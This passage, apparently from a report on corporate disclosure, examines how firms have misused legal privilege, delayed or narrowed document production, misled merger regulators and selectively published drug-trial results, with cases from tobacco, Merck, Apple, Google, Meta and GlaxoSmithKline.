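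Those documents were about 17% of everything the companies had withheld. That figure isn't the share of claims that were improper, because some of the documents had been privileged until the crime-fraud finding, and the categories that Gehan upheld surely included some bad claims. He upheld the category about young people in the main collection, although in the Liggett round he had rejected the claims in that category because the documents were only covering letters.

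In 2006 Gladys Kessler, the federal judge in the US government's case against the tobacco industry, also found that the companies had misused privilege to conceal research.

Courts have used similar reasoning against other industries. Georgia-Pacific, which had sold an asbestos-containing joint compound, paid for several published studies and then claimed that its dealings with the scientists were work product. The plaintiffs argued that publication had opened the communications behind the studies to discovery, according to the trial judge's decision, available from New York Courts. In *In re New York City Asbestos Litigation* (2013), the New York Supreme Court's Appellate Division upheld an order requiring the company to produce the underlying data and submit its communications to a private review for signs of fraud.

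### How many claims survive a second look

Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in September 2004, after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. In the lawsuits that followed, the company produced over two million documents and withheld about 30,000 as privileged, mostly internal emails and their attachments. Judge Eldon Fallon read all 30,000, nearly 500,000 pages, and rejected many of the claims. Merck appealed, and the appeals court suggested that he try again with a sample. *In re Vioxx* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, 2007), Fallon's later opinion, describes the second review. Merck chose about 2,000 documents that it considered representative, and the plaintiffs added about 600 that they needed for upcoming testimony. Paul Rice, a law professor and an authority on privilege, reviewed them as special master. He told Merck his initial view of each document,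 let it send more evidence, and then looked again at those still in dispute.

A random sample of 2,000 would have estimated the share of bad claims to within about two percentage points. Neither side's sample was random, so the pass rates from this exercise can't safely be applied to the other 27,000 documents. Rice's reasoning is easier to apply more widely. Merck argued that regulation affected nearly everything a drug company did, so its lawyers' work was legal almost by definition. Rice accepted that regulation mattered, but not that it made everything that passed through the legal department privileged. He also reasoned that when an employee sends a draft to lawyers and managers at the same time, the company will struggle to show that legal advice was the main purpose.

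Apple's case gives a cleaner measurement because the company reviewed its own privilege claims a second time. In 2021 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ordered Apple to let app developers direct customers to payment methods outside its App Store. Epic Games complained in 2024 that Apple was evading the order with a new commission on such purchases, and the judge demanded the documents showing how Apple had decided on the commission. Apple withheld tens of thousands of them as privileged. After a magistrate judge doubted its claims, Apple agreed to re-review them and withdrew about 42%.

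In April 2025 Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in contempt of the 2021 order. She found that it had used privilege claims to delay the case and hide its decision-making, and ordered it to pay for the special masters who had checked the claims and for Epic's legal fees on the issue. Apple appealed, and that December an appeals court largely upheld the contempt ruling but set aside part of the remedy. The 42% figure shows how unreliable one company's first review was in a dispute where delay was profitable. It doesn't measure how often companies in general wrongly claim privilege, because judges order second reviews mainly when the first one already looks bad.

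### Copying lawyers at Google, advising researchers at Meta

In March 2022 the US Justice Department asked the judge in its search case to punish Google for a training programme called "Communicate with Care". The department said that Google had taught employees to add a lawyer to sensitive emails about business deals, mark them privileged and ask the lawyer for advice, whether or not they wanted any. In many of the emails the lawyer never replied. Google denied the accusation and said that it taught its staff about privilege and when to seek legal advice, like other companies.

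A lawyer may read an email and see no problem, so silence doesn't prove that the request for advice was a sham. But a long run of unanswered requests, on deals the business team was negotiating anyway, is hard to explain as a search for advice. Judge Mehta declined to impose sanctions in 2022. In the advertising case in 2025, Judge Brinkema wrote that Google's conduct might well deserve sanctions, referring to both its "misuse of the attorney-client privilege" and the deleted chats.

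In Meta's case, the lawyers did give advice. The District of Columbia sued the company in 2023, alleging it had misled the public about the harm its platforms do to young people. In October 2025 Yvonne Williams, a judge of the District's Superior Court, applied the crime-fraud exception to messages in which Meta's lawyers had advised its researchers to block, remove or limit findings about teenagers. She found that the advice was meant to reduce the company's liability. Meta called the exchanges routine and appropriate and said nobody had deleted any research findings.

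The ruling allows the District to use the messages but does not decide whether Meta deceived anyone. Lawyers often have good reasons to edit a researcher's draft, for example when it treats a correlation as proof of harm. Editing becomes a problem when it changes what the company's managers or the public can learn while the company continues to reassure them. Fitzpatrick had objected to the same combination in Minnesota.

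### The case for strong privilege

People are more candid with lawyers when their conversations are confidential. In *Upjohn* (1981), which concerned a drug company's internal inquiry into payments to foreign officials, the US Supreme Court held that privilege could cover what ordinary employees told the company's lawyers. Without that protection, a firm that suspected wrongdoing might choose not to question its employees. The Court kept the rule that the underlying facts remain open to discovery.

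Imwinkelried and McCall (1999), in *Minnesota v. Philip Morris, Inc*, apply the argument to safety research. They agree that Gehan was right to order disclosure but think his rules would have bad effects in other cases. Under those rules, privilege depends on whether the main purpose of a study was legal. A manufacturer that hires an expert after an accident to prepare for a lawsuit can meet that test, but one that continuously studies its product to make it safer will nearly always fail, because improving a product is a business purpose. The law therefore gives more protection to a firm that waits until someone is hurt before doing research. Imwinkelried and McCall also criticise Gehan's broad version of the crime-fraud exception, because a client who can't predict when privilege will fail may not speak freely.

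Imwinkelried and McCall suggest a privilege for "self-critical analysis" instead. Many states already protect hospital committees that review medical mistakes, and by the late 1990s twenty states protected companies' environmental audits. A firm would lose the new privilege if it put its research "in issue" by publishing a misleading selection of it, so the tobacco companies would still have had to disclose theirs. When Imwinkelried and McCall wrote, most courts had refused to recognise a general privilege of this kind.

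Their strongest evidence is an agreement among the cigarette makers not to do biological research on smoking in their own laboratories. Gehan inferred the agreement from internal papers and testimony. In 1970 R.J. Reynolds abruptly closed its animal laboratory and dismissed 26 scientists after early tests had found emphysema in animals that inhaled smoke. The company cited business reasons. Helmut Wakeham, a senior scientist at Philip Morris, had written that "the liability suit situation" was keeping the industry's scientists from contributing.

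This supports the claim that fear of lawsuits suppresses research, but it is weaker evidence that privilege would have helped. The companies already behaved as if they could keep research secret, and until 1998 they mostly did, yet they still avoided doing studies. A finding that cigarettes cause emphysema would have obliged them to warn smokers whether or not the report was privileged, so privilege would not have removed that reason to avoid the research.

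Legal privilege would remain strong even if claims like Apple's and Google's were policed much more closely. Apple conceded that the claims it withdrew were unfounded, so rejecting them would not threaten legitimate privilege. The same is true of the claims in the Google complaint if the Justice Department was right, because a request for advice that nobody wants does not need protection.

Privilege is harder to judge when the legal advice is genuine. Committee on Government Reform and Oversight's *Secret Attorney-Client Documents Are Evidence of Potential Crimes or Fraud* (1997), a report by the committee's minority staff, describes memos about a cigarette Liggett had developed with the metal palladium in the tobacco. In tests on mice it cut cancerous tumours by up to 100%, and one memo predicted "major health benefits". Liggett's general counsel worried that selling it would imply that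 the company's other cigarettes were dangerous and so invite lawsuits. The staff concluded that this was why Liggett never marketed it. A company needs to be able to ask its lawyer about such risks in private, but while the advice stayed secret, smokers could not know that Liggett had a cigarette it believed to be safer.

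## How firms answer requests: searching, reading narrowly and delaying

A company that has kept a document and can't claim privilege over it still decides how to search for it, how to read the request and when to hand it over. These choices are harder to police than privilege claims. Regulators can see from a privilege log that a lawyer has withheld a memo, but they have no such record of a memo that a search missed.

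### Thirty-five million pages in Minnesota

In 1994 Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that represented Brown & Williamson, made public about 4,000 pages of internal papers from the company and its British affiliates. Many American lawyers thought that people suing the industry now had all the documents they needed. When Minnesota sued that August, the cigarette companies offered to hand over only what they had already produced in other lawsuits.

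Minnesota refused, and over four years it obtained about 35 million pages. Ciresi and colleagues report that Philip Morris, which had produced about 140,000 pages in all its earlier cases, now produced more than six million. Brown & Williamson went from 1,350 pages to more than four million. The British American Tobacco companies in England, which had never produced any, handed over several million. Many millions of the pages dated from the 1950s to the 1970s, so the companies had held them through decades of lawsuits without losing a case.

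The leaked pages were full of damaging admissions, but they came from one corporate family. The production covered the whole industry and contained 8,750 times as many pages as Williams had leaked, but much of it was useless. Walburn (1999), one of the state's lawyers, recalls in *The Role of the Once-confidential Industry Documents* that the companies delivered documents as late as they could, then sent truckloads faster than the lawyers could read them. Thousands of pages concerned tobacco beetles. Walburn says the team copied only 1% to 2% of the pages that reached the Minneapolis depository, or at most 700,000.

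The beetles don't prove that anyone padded the files, because Minnesota had asked for a great deal and a company that leaves out apparently irrelevant papers can be accused of hiding something. But a large volume of documents helps a defendant even when nobody intends it to. Judge Fitzpatrick calculated that five lawyers working twelve hours a day, five days a week, would need nine years to read nine million pages at a minute each. At that speed, 35 million pages would take them about 37 years.

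Some of the delay was deliberate. In 1988 a lawyer for R.J. Reynolds wrote in a memo that the company had won its cases by making its opponents spend all their money. The companies' lawyers also told Minnesota that they did not understand terms in its requests, including "addictive", "safer cigarettes" and "document destruction policies". Brown & Williamson objected to the definition of "smoking and health" because it included effects "potentially or possibly related to smoking". On its own, that objection might be ordinary caution, since the definition was broad and lawyers who don't object early may lose the right to object later. The cigarette makers' claim that they did not understand "advertising, marketing or promotion of cigarettes" is harder to believe.

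Philip Morris also took a narrow view of which files were its own. It did some of its most important health research through foreign affiliates, including a laboratory in Cologne, and argued that it did not have to produce documents held by companies that Minnesota had not sued. Walburn quotes a handwritten note by Thomas Osdene, a senior Philip Morris research official, that begins "Ship all documents to Cologne". Osdene allowed telephone calls and telexes, adding that "these will be destroyed". When the state's lawyers questioned him about the note under oath, he invoked his constitutional right not to incriminate himself.

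### How the plaintiffs got the companies' indexes

In the 1980s, after smokers' lawsuits in New Jersey forced the release of some internal papers, the tobacco industry's lawyers began indexing their clients' documents on smoking and health. In March 1995 Judge Fitzpatrick ordered each side to produce any index it already had. The companies first said they had none that the order covered, but later claimed that the indexes were protected as their lawyers' work product. R.J. Reynolds told the court it had spent $90 million on its index.

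The companies reasonably argued that a lawyer's choice of which documents to list, and how to describe them, may reveal what worries the client. They also argued that an opponent who receives the list gets years of expensive work for free. Fitzpatrick read samples in private and separated the lawyers' opinions from plain facts. He ordered the companies to hand over document numbers, dates, authors, recipients, exact titles and document types, but let them black out everything else, including titles and authors that the lawyers had only inferred. He reasoned that nobody could work out the lawyers' strategy from the selection because it contained millions of entries.

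The fight lasted sixteen months and took eight orders from Fitzpatrick. The companies appealed without success to two Minnesota courts and the US Supreme Court. The plaintiffs then used the indexes to choose what to read and to help them challenge privilege claims. The indexes also made it riskier for the companies to withhold a listed document, because the plaintiffs knew it existed and could ask where it was. In the withholding formula from the first section, this raised q, the chance of being caught, for every listed document.

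### Where the discretion lies in a merger second request

Companies now keep far more records than the cigarette makers did, and they search them with software. To answer a merger second request, a company first supplies organisation charts, which it and the agency use to negotiate the list of custodians. In 2006 the FTC began offering a presumptive limit of 35 custodians to companies that accepted conditions, such as delivering documents well before they declared their response complete.

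The company then copies the custodians' files, removes duplicates and looks for documents that the request covers. It may use search terms, computer-assisted review or both. In computer-assisted review, lawyers read a sample and mark which documents are relevant. The software learns from their choices and ranks the remaining documents. The lawyers then read the highest-ranked ones, correcting the software's mistakes as they go, and stop when few new relevant documents turn up. The agencies' standard instructions require the company to explain its method in advance and report its recall, the share of all relevant documents that the search found.

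Firms exercise most of their discretion before anyone calculates that figure. Suppose the custodians hold 70% of the relevant documents, the search terms catch 70% of those, and the software finds 80% of what the terms caught. The company can truthfully report 80% recall for its software, although it has produced only 39% of the relevant documents (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8). Similarly, if the lawyers who mark the training sample interpret a request about "competitors" as excluding start-ups, the software will apply that interpretation to millions of files.

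Merging companies have less reason to stall than a company defending an existing business, but they gain by delivering a huge volume of documents just before the agency's thirty-day review period begins. The agencies therefore negotiate timing agreements, in which the companies promise to wait longer before closing, typically 60 to 90 days in the FTC's 2018 model agreement.

### Search terms in Meta's fight with the European Commission

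In March 2019 the European Commission sent Facebook, now Meta, a binding request with more than 100 questions about its business, including its use of data. At first, the Commission left the searching to Facebook, which chose its own search terms and had its outside lawyers decide which results were relevant. According to Alessi's (2026) lecture slides on the case, *T-451/20*, Facebook submitted only a handful of documents when the Commission had expected many more.

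The Commission already had a second source, leaked Facebook emails about which outside developers should get access to users' data, which a committee of the British Parliament had published in December 2018. In November 2019 the Commission adopted a new request that specified the custodians and the search terms. It used Facebook's own terms for one group of employees and wrote new ones for another, drawing on the leaked emails and Facebook's earlier answers. After months of negotiation it issued a narrower version in May 2020, cutting the number of custodians from 58 to three and threatening a penalty of €8 million for each day that Facebook failed to comply.

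The files of three executives still contained 729,417 matching documents, according to the General Court (2020), the EU court that hears such challenges first. Facebook handed over 645,459 and disputed the remaining 83,958, about 11.5%. Facebook said the disputed documents included letters to partners, children and doctors, personal wills, staff complaints, correspondence with heads of state and papers about the company's taxes.

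Facebook objected especially to four search terms that people use about almost anything: "big question", "for free", "not good for us" and "shut* down" (the asterisk also catches variants such as "shutting down"). The Commission had taken them from particular emails, as the General Court's *Meta Platforms Ireland v Commission* (2023) explains. "Big question" came from an instruction to deny certain firms access to Facebook's programming interfaces, where it described the strategic decision still to be made. "Shut down" came from an email approving restrictions on Vine, a video app. A search for a formal term such as "exclusion of competitors" would probably have missed both emails.

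In October 2020 the court's president gave Facebook part of what it wanted. He found that such broad search terms were bound to catch unrelated material, and that the request resembled a dawn raid without the protections companies have during one. He let Facebook put sensitive personal documents unconnected with its business in a virtual data room. A few Commission officials could read them there with Facebook's lawyers present and decide which belonged in the case file. Facebook had to deliver the rest of the disputed documents in the usual way.

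Meta lost the main case in May 2023. The court asked only whether the Commission could reasonably have supposed, when it sent the request, that the information might help establish an infringement. Meta had offered its four phrases as examples and said that going through every term would be unreasonable, if not impossible, but the court refused to judge the request as a whole. It reviewed only the terms that Meta had specifically challenged in its original application, upheld them, and presumed the others valid.

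Meta appealed. In the parallel case about Facebook Marketplace, it argues that the Commission knew in advance that most of the results would be irrelevant, and that the court's approach puts no limits on the Commission's discretion, according to EUR-Lex's *Appeal brought on 3 August 2023 by Meta Platforms Ireland Ltd* (2024). In February 2026 Athanasios Rantos, an adviser to the EU's highest court, proposed dismissing both appeals, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Rantos proposes the dismissal of the appeals by Meta Platforms* (2026). He reasoned that a search term can be lawful even if most of what it catches is irrelevant, Courthouse News reported. His opinion does not bind the judges.

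Meta's complaint about limits has some merit. A hundred search terms might each be defensible and together still return an unreasonable amount of private correspondence, and a court that examines them one at a time will never consider the total. But a company can run the terms on its own files and see the results, while the Commission can't do so until it receives the documents. A company that objects with figures for each term gives the court specific objections to rule on, and it may also get a narrower request, as Facebook did during the negotiations.

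The outcome doesn't show that Facebook's first search was dishonest. The search terms may have been poor, or its lawyers may have read the questions as a reasonable person would. The Marketplace investigation ended in November 2024 with a fine of €798 million, which Meta said it would appeal. At €8 million a day, the penalty for refusing the request could have reached that amount in about a hundred days. The daily penalty gave Facebook a much stronger reason to produce the documents than a one-off fine of the usual size would have.

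### Delay and false testimony in Epic v. Apple

Apple's dispute with Epic Games shows what a company can gain from delay. In January 2024, Apple began charging a commission of up to 27% on purchases made through links to outside websites. In May, Judge Gonzalez Rogers demanded documents about the commission. The longer Apple took to produce them, the longer it could keep charging the commission.

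Apple first estimated that it would need to review about 650,000 documents, and the court set a deadline of 30 September 2024. Four days before the deadline, Apple said the number had passed 1.3 million and asked for two more weeks. Thomas Hixson, the magistrate judge handling the documents, refused. He wrote that Apple must have known the count for weeks, and he described the situation as a moral hazard, because the documents concerned Apple's own compliance and could only hurt the company.

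In her April 2025 contempt ruling, Gonzalez Rogers condemned Apple's delaying tactics and also found that Alex Roman, a vice-president of finance, had lied under oath. He had testified that Apple did not know what commission it would charge until 16 January 2024, but internal documents showed that it had settled the main parts of the plan in July 2023. Apple's lawyers did not correct him. The judge referred the matter to federal prosecutors to consider criminal contempt. Apple said it strongly disagreed with the decision.

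The false testimony failed only because the documents eventually came out. At the first round of hearings, in 2024, the judge had little except the witnesses' word, and if she had ruled then, she might have accepted Roman's account. Delaying documents until after a decision can therefore have the same effect as concealing them.

### Altered and missing merger documents

Companies planning a large merger must send the US agencies certain documents with their first notification, before any second request. These include analyses of the deal that officers or directors received and that discuss competition or market shares. The agencies use them to decide whether to look further, so a missing analysis can prevent an investigation.

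In January 2025 the Justice Department sued KKR, a private equity firm, over at least 16 deals from 2021 and 2022. It alleged that KKR had altered some documents before filing them, left out other required documents, and in some cases not notified the agencies at all. KKR sued the department the same day, arguing that the filing rules were vague, that the government was punishing it for inadvertent mistakes, and that the deals had raised no competition concerns.

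These accusations need different proof. A junior lawyer can overlook an analysis in good faith, particularly if the rules are unclear about which drafts count. Removing a passage on competition from an existing document and then filing it as the original is much harder to explain as a misunderstanding. But people also revise drafts for ordinary reasons during a deal, so the timing of an edit and the instructions behind it matter.

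The penalty for breaking the notification law also grows with time. In 2025 it could reach $53,088 a day, or about $58 million for a single deal over three years. This is useful because an omission that is hard to detect tends to last longer, and so costs the firm more when someone finds it.

### Fines for misleading answers

The European Commission has fined several companies for giving it wrong or incomplete information during merger reviews. The last column below applies the withholding formula. If a company has a 20% chance of being caught, a fine deters it only if answering truthfully would cost it less than a quarter of that fine.

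| Company and year of fine | Deal | What the company got wrong | Fine | Cost of honesty above which withholding pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2017 | Purchase of WhatsApp, $19 billion | Said that it could not reliably match users' accounts on the two services automatically | €110 million | €27.5 million |
| General Electric, 2019 | Purchase of LM Wind Power, about €1.5 billion | Said that it was not developing a more powerful offshore wind turbine | €52 million | €13 million |
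| Sigma-Aldrich, 2021 | Sale to Merck KGaA, about €13 billion | Left out a research project closely linked to a business that it had to sell | €7.5 million | €1.9 million |

Facebook's fine was less than 1% of the price of WhatsApp, and Sigma-Aldrich's was about 0.06% of its deal. General Electric's was about 3.5% of its deal, but only about a twentieth of the legal maximum, which is 1% of the company's turnover. If a truthful answer had delayed one of these deals for months or forced a company to sell a valuable business, the cost could easily have exceeded the figure in the last column. The Commission can also revoke an approval that rested on incorrect information, which would be a far larger penalty, but it did not do so in these three cases.

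The fines don't prove that the companies made this calculation. Facebook said its errors were unintentional, and the Commission said the wrong answer had not affected its approval of the deal. If Facebook expected approval anyway, it had almost nothing to gain from misleading the Commission. General Electric withdrew its notification, filed a corrected one and won approval within weeks.

In two of the cases, the Commission learned the truth from a source other than the company's answers. WhatsApp announced in 2016 that it would link users' phone numbers with Facebook accounts. In the General Electric case, a third party revealed that the company was already offering customers a larger turbine. A company that hides a planned product will usually expose itself by launching it, but nothing comparable exposes a company that hides an internal study.

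### Honest error and real burden

Searches can miss most of the relevant documents even when the people running them want to find them. In 1985 the researchers David Blair and M. E. Maron tested a database of about 40,000 documents that lawyers were using to defend a lawsuit over a train accident. The lawyers believed that their searches had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but they had found only about 20%. One reason was that staff had often called the accident an "event", an "incident" or a "situation". The lawyers were searching for material to help their own client, so they weren't missing documents on purpose.

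Search software has improved greatly since then, but the experiment is still a reason not to treat a missed document as evidence of bad faith. It also explains why leaked emails helped the Commission so much. An outsider who knows how employees write can choose better search terms than one who knows only the legal issue.

The costs companies complain about are real too. In 2012 Nicholas Pace and Laura Zakaras, of the research institute RAND, studied 57 large document productions by eight companies and found that lawyers' review accounted for about 73% of the cost. A 2014 survey by Peter Boberg and Andrew Dick put the median cost of answering a merger second request at about $4.3 million. That is a small part of the price of a billion-dollar deal but a serious burden for a small company, particularly one that turns out to have done nothing wrong. The figures come from companies and their advisers,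 who have an interest in high estimates, although they reflect actual bills.

Companies create some of that burden themselves. R.J. Reynolds spent $90 million indexing its files to defend itself, and the index later made it easier for its opponents to search the documents. Fighting every definition also adds to a company's legal fees.

Contradictions in a company's conduct are therefore clearer signs of gaming than a low search yield or a large bill. The cigarette makers denied having indexes that the court's order covered, and later argued that those indexes were too valuable to their lawyers to share. Only days before its deadline, Apple reported that its document count had doubled. Neither looks like the result of an imperfect search. Facebook's handful of documents in 2019 is more ambiguous, and an outsider could tell whether the company was gaming the request only by checking a sample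 of what its lawyers had set aside.

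## Selective disclosure of research on harm

A company can hand over every document a regulator requests and still mislead doctors, customers and parents, because it decides which of its studies to publish. Selective disclosure means releasing favourable evidence and holding back the unfavourable, and a company can do it without making a false statement. It affects investigators too, since they often open a case only after published evidence raises concern.

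### Why silence should give a firm away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why hiding bad evidence ought to fail. Suppose a firm has tested its product and obtained a quality score, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The firm can publish the score or withhold it, but can't fake it. Buyers know the firm has a score and pay in proportion to the quality they expect.

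If every firm kept quiet, buyers would assume the average quality, 0.5. Any firm with a higher score would then do better by publishing. Once those firms publish, buyers infer that a silent firm scored between 0 and 0.5, so they assume 0.25. Firms with scores between 0.25 and 0.5 now gain by publishing too, and buyers lower their estimate for silent firms to 0.125. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a firm with the worst possible score has nothing to gain from publishing.

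The argument that firms will disclose even bad results holds only if publishing costs little, buyers trust what firms publish, buyers draw the right conclusion from silence, and buyers know that the firm has a result. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, dropped the last assumption to explain why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, which would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings.

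In Dye's version the firm has no evidence with probability p, and outsiders can't check. Let t be the score below which firms hide their results. Two groups of firms are now silent. A share p of all firms have no evidence, and their average quality is 0.5. A share (1 − p)t are hiding a score, and their average quality is t/2. A firm that scored exactly t must gain nothing either way, so buyers must value silence at t:

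t = [p × ½ + (1 − p)t × t/2] / [p + (1 − p)t]

The solution is t = √p/(1 + √p), and firms hide every result below t. When p is zero, so is t, and firms disclose everything, as before. The cutoff is 0.31 at p = 0.2 and 0.41 at p = 0.5. About 55% of silent firms are hiding something at p = 0.2, but only about 29% are at p = 0.5, so buyers are right to be less suspicious of a silent firm when p is higher.

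A company can stop a study after a worrying early result and truthfully say that it has no finding. Outsiders can't distinguish it from a company that never looked. In Dye's model, a firm would still accept free information because it could always keep a bad result to itself. Real firms have a reason to refuse it, since a lawsuit or a leak may expose a result they would never have published.

### How suspicious people are in practice

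The economists Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin published a laboratory test of unravelling in 2021. They paired volunteers at random. One of each pair, the sender, saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to the other, the receiver, or send nothing. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more for high guesses, whatever the true number. Receivers knew that every sender had a number, so in theory only senders with a 1 had any reason to withhold it.

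Senders showed high numbers and often withheld low ones. Receivers who were shown no number guessed too high. Senders predicted this mistake fairly accurately, so it made sense for them to withhold low numbers. Receivers became more suspicious when the experimenters repeatedly told them the true numbers.

The stakes were small and the game was simple, so the size of the error may not carry over to patients or investors. But people outside a laboratory rarely get the feedback that helped the receivers, because nobody tells a patient what an unpublished trial found. The error can also mislead buyers badly. If every firm had a score and buyers always treated silence as a score of 0.4, firms would hide everything below 0.4. If scores were evenly spread, the hidden ones would average 0.2, so buyers would think silent firms were, on average, twice as good as they were.

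### What regulators saw and what journals printed

Measuring selective disclosure requires a complete list of studies, including unpublished ones. Drug regulation provides such a list because a company that wants to sell a medicine in the United States must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of its trials, good and bad. In 2008, Erick Turner, a psychiatrist and former FDA drug reviewer, and his colleagues compared the agency's files on 12 antidepressants with what medical journals had published.

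The files covered 74 trials with about 12,500 patients. The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. It judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Journals published three of these as such, published 11 in a way that made the drug appear to work, and never published the remaining 22. A doctor who read every published trial would therefore have seen 48 apparent successes in 51 trials (94%), while the FDA had counted 38 in 74 (51%).

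Some drugs gained far more from selective reporting than others. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, which reuses Turner's data, gives the share of trials with unpublished results as zero for fluoxetine (Prozac), 60% for sertraline (Zoloft) and 67% for bupropion. Using the FDA's data instead of the published data cut the estimated benefit by 10% for fluoxetine but by 41% for nefazodone. A doctor who used the published data to compare two antidepressants would have seen differences that partly reflected what the companies had chosen to publish.

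Selective publication exaggerated the benefits that doctors and patients weighed against side effects, but it did not get a useless drug approved, since all 12 drugs still beat a placebo in the FDA's data. Ioannidis (2008), in *Effectiveness of antidepressants*, took a harsher view of the same evidence and asked whether the drugs' reputation was a myth.

Turner's team could not tell whether companies had never submitted the disappointing trials or editors had rejected them as dull. Neither explanation accounts well for the 11 trials that journals published with a better result than the FDA had found.

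A follow-up, *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022), examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. The FDA had again judged half of them positive, and journals had published all of those. Of the other 15, journals reported seven (47%) as unfavourable, compared with roughly 10% for the older drugs. The gap between the published benefit and the benefit in the FDA's data also halved, from about 0.10 to about 0.05 standard deviations (a measure of how much patients' scores vary).

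With only fifteen trials, the true rate of honest reporting could plausibly be anywhere from about 21% to 73%, but the improvement is still large. It came after leading journals began requiring companies to register trials in advance, Congress made them post the results, and several scandals embarrassed the industry. The comparison can't show which of these mattered most.

### Paxil, Vioxx and Tamiflu

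In 2001 a journal article described the antidepressant Paxil (paroxetine) as "generally well tolerated and effective" for depressed adolescents. The manufacturer, SmithKline Beecham, had paid for the trial it reported on, Study 329, which enrolled 275 teenagers. Paxil had not beaten the placebo on either of the two main outcomes the researchers had chosen in advance. The article instead emphasised measures on which the drug had done better, some of which the researchers had added later. An internal company document from 1998 had warned that it would be "commercially unacceptable" to state that the drug had not been shown to work.

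New York's attorney general sued the company's successor, GlaxoSmithKline, in 2004 for hiding unfavourable trials in children. GlaxoSmithKline denied wrongdoing, paid $2.5 million and agreed to post trial results online. In 2012 it pleaded guilty to several federal charges, one of them for promoting Paxil for patients under 18, and paid $3 billion in total. Independent researchers who reanalysed the trial in 2015 concluded that Paxil had not worked and that more of the teenagers taking it had suicidal thoughts or behaviour than the article had reported. GlaxoSmithKline, which had given them the data, replied that the risk of suicidal behaviour was already well known.

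Beyond Study 329, unpublished trials also changed how researchers assessed antidepressants for young people. *Perspectives on the Efficacy of Antidepressants for Child and Adolescent Depression* describes a review of published trials that found a small benefit in young people from Paxil and similar drugs, about three or four points on a scale that runs from 17 to 113. Another team added six unpublished trials obtained through the British medicines regulator and concluded in 2004 that the risks could outweigh the benefits for most of these drugs, but not fluoxetine.

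The dispute over Merck's painkiller Vioxx was about the date on which researchers stopped counting heart problems in a trial. In 2000 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published the Merck trial, which compared Vioxx with an older drug, naproxen. The article's figures were based on 17 heart attacks among patients on Vioxx and four among those on naproxen. Three more Vioxx patients had heart attacks after the cut-off date but before the trial ended. The researchers kept counting stomach problems, where Vioxx looked better, for a month after they stopped counting heart problems. Including the three heart attacks would have raised the ratio from 4.25 to 5.

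The journal's editors published an "expression of concern" in 2005. The authors replied that they had followed a cut-off set in advance, and Merck pointed out that it had reported the three heart attacks to the FDA, which made them public in early 2001. Merck also argued that the ratio was high because naproxen protected the heart, not because Vioxx damaged it. Readers could not judge whether the early cut-off was an honest choice, because the article did not explain that the two dates differed.

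Governments bought large stocks of the flu drug Tamiflu in the 2000s, and Britain alone spent £424 million. Many officials believed the drug prevented complications such as pneumonia. Much of the evidence for this came from a pooled analysis of ten trials by its maker, Roche, but the company had published only two of the trials in full. A Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, pointed this out in 2009 to reviewers from Cochrane, a network of researchers who assess medical evidence.

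The reviewers asked Roche for its clinical study reports, the full accounts that companies write for regulators. Roche offered data if the reviewers signed a confidentiality agreement, but they refused. The *British Medical Journal* campaigned on their behalf, and Roche handed over the reports in 2013. The reviewers concluded in 2014 that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms by about 17 hours and that there was no reliable evidence that it kept people out of hospital. Roche rejected their methods. In 2015, a Roche-funded team found fewer hospital admissions among patients with test-confirmed flu who took Tamiflu. Both teams worked from the trial evidence, so outsiders could compare their reasoning, which had been impossible in 2009.

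In all three cases, regulators eventually received much of the missing evidence, but this only partly protected the public because doctors and governments relied on the journals.

### Did the duty to post results work?

A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials, including universities as well as companies, to post results publicly on ClinicalTrials.gov, generally within a year of completing the trial. The FDA can now fine a sponsor up to $15,107 a day, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA sends notices to more than 2200 sponsors*, so posting a result a year late could cost about $5.5 million.

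Compliance was poor at first. Monique Anderson and colleagues found in 2015 that sponsors had posted results on time for 13% of the trials that probably fell under the law, and had posted them at all for 38%. Nicholas DeVito and colleagues put the figures at 41% and 64% in 2020. In 2026 the FDA estimated that 29.6% of trials very likely to fall under the law still had no results, so sponsors had posted about 70%. An independent tracker put the missing share at 21.5%, according to TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities*. These studies counted different sets of trials, and some of the gain comes from results posted late, but compliance has clearly improved.

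Reporting of trial results improved without any fines. By mid-2026 the FDA had sent 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on penalties lists no payment by any of the eight recipients. In October 2026 the agency sent two more notices, to the drug companies Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). The FDA had earlier asked Duchesnay about missing results from a trial of a nausea drug in pregnant adolescents.

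The agency has reasons for caution. TranspariMED, which campaigns for trial reporting, acknowledges the law is so complicated that officials must go through each trial's files to decide whether it applies. When another campaign group petitioned for fines, the agency refused, citing its discretion, but agreed to publish its preliminary warnings, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

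On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, covering over 3,000 trials, to remind them of their duty to report results. Till Bruckner, TranspariMED's founder, expects hundreds of missing results to appear, because reminders have worked in Europe. Christopher Morten, a law professor who led the petition, feared the effort would be "more symbolic than substantive". Europe still has missing results too. Formindep (2026), a French group that campaigns for independent medical information, noted in a published letter that sponsors had failed to post results for 17 of the 25 trials under France's supervision whose results were due.

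The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results". The agency's figure doesn't prove that, because it counts all missing results, which may or may not have been unfavorable. TranspariMED thinks deliberate concealment is less of a problem at universities, where researchers have little to gain professionally from writing up a failed treatment. Anderson's team found that companies had posted results on time more often than universities had.

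Even so, a company with one damaging trial faces only a weak deterrent against withholding it. The penalty S in the withholding formula could reach millions of dollars, but the FDA has never imposed it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns its clients that missing results could also hurt them in private lawsuits and when they try to sell the business, and those costs may worry them more than an FDA penalty.

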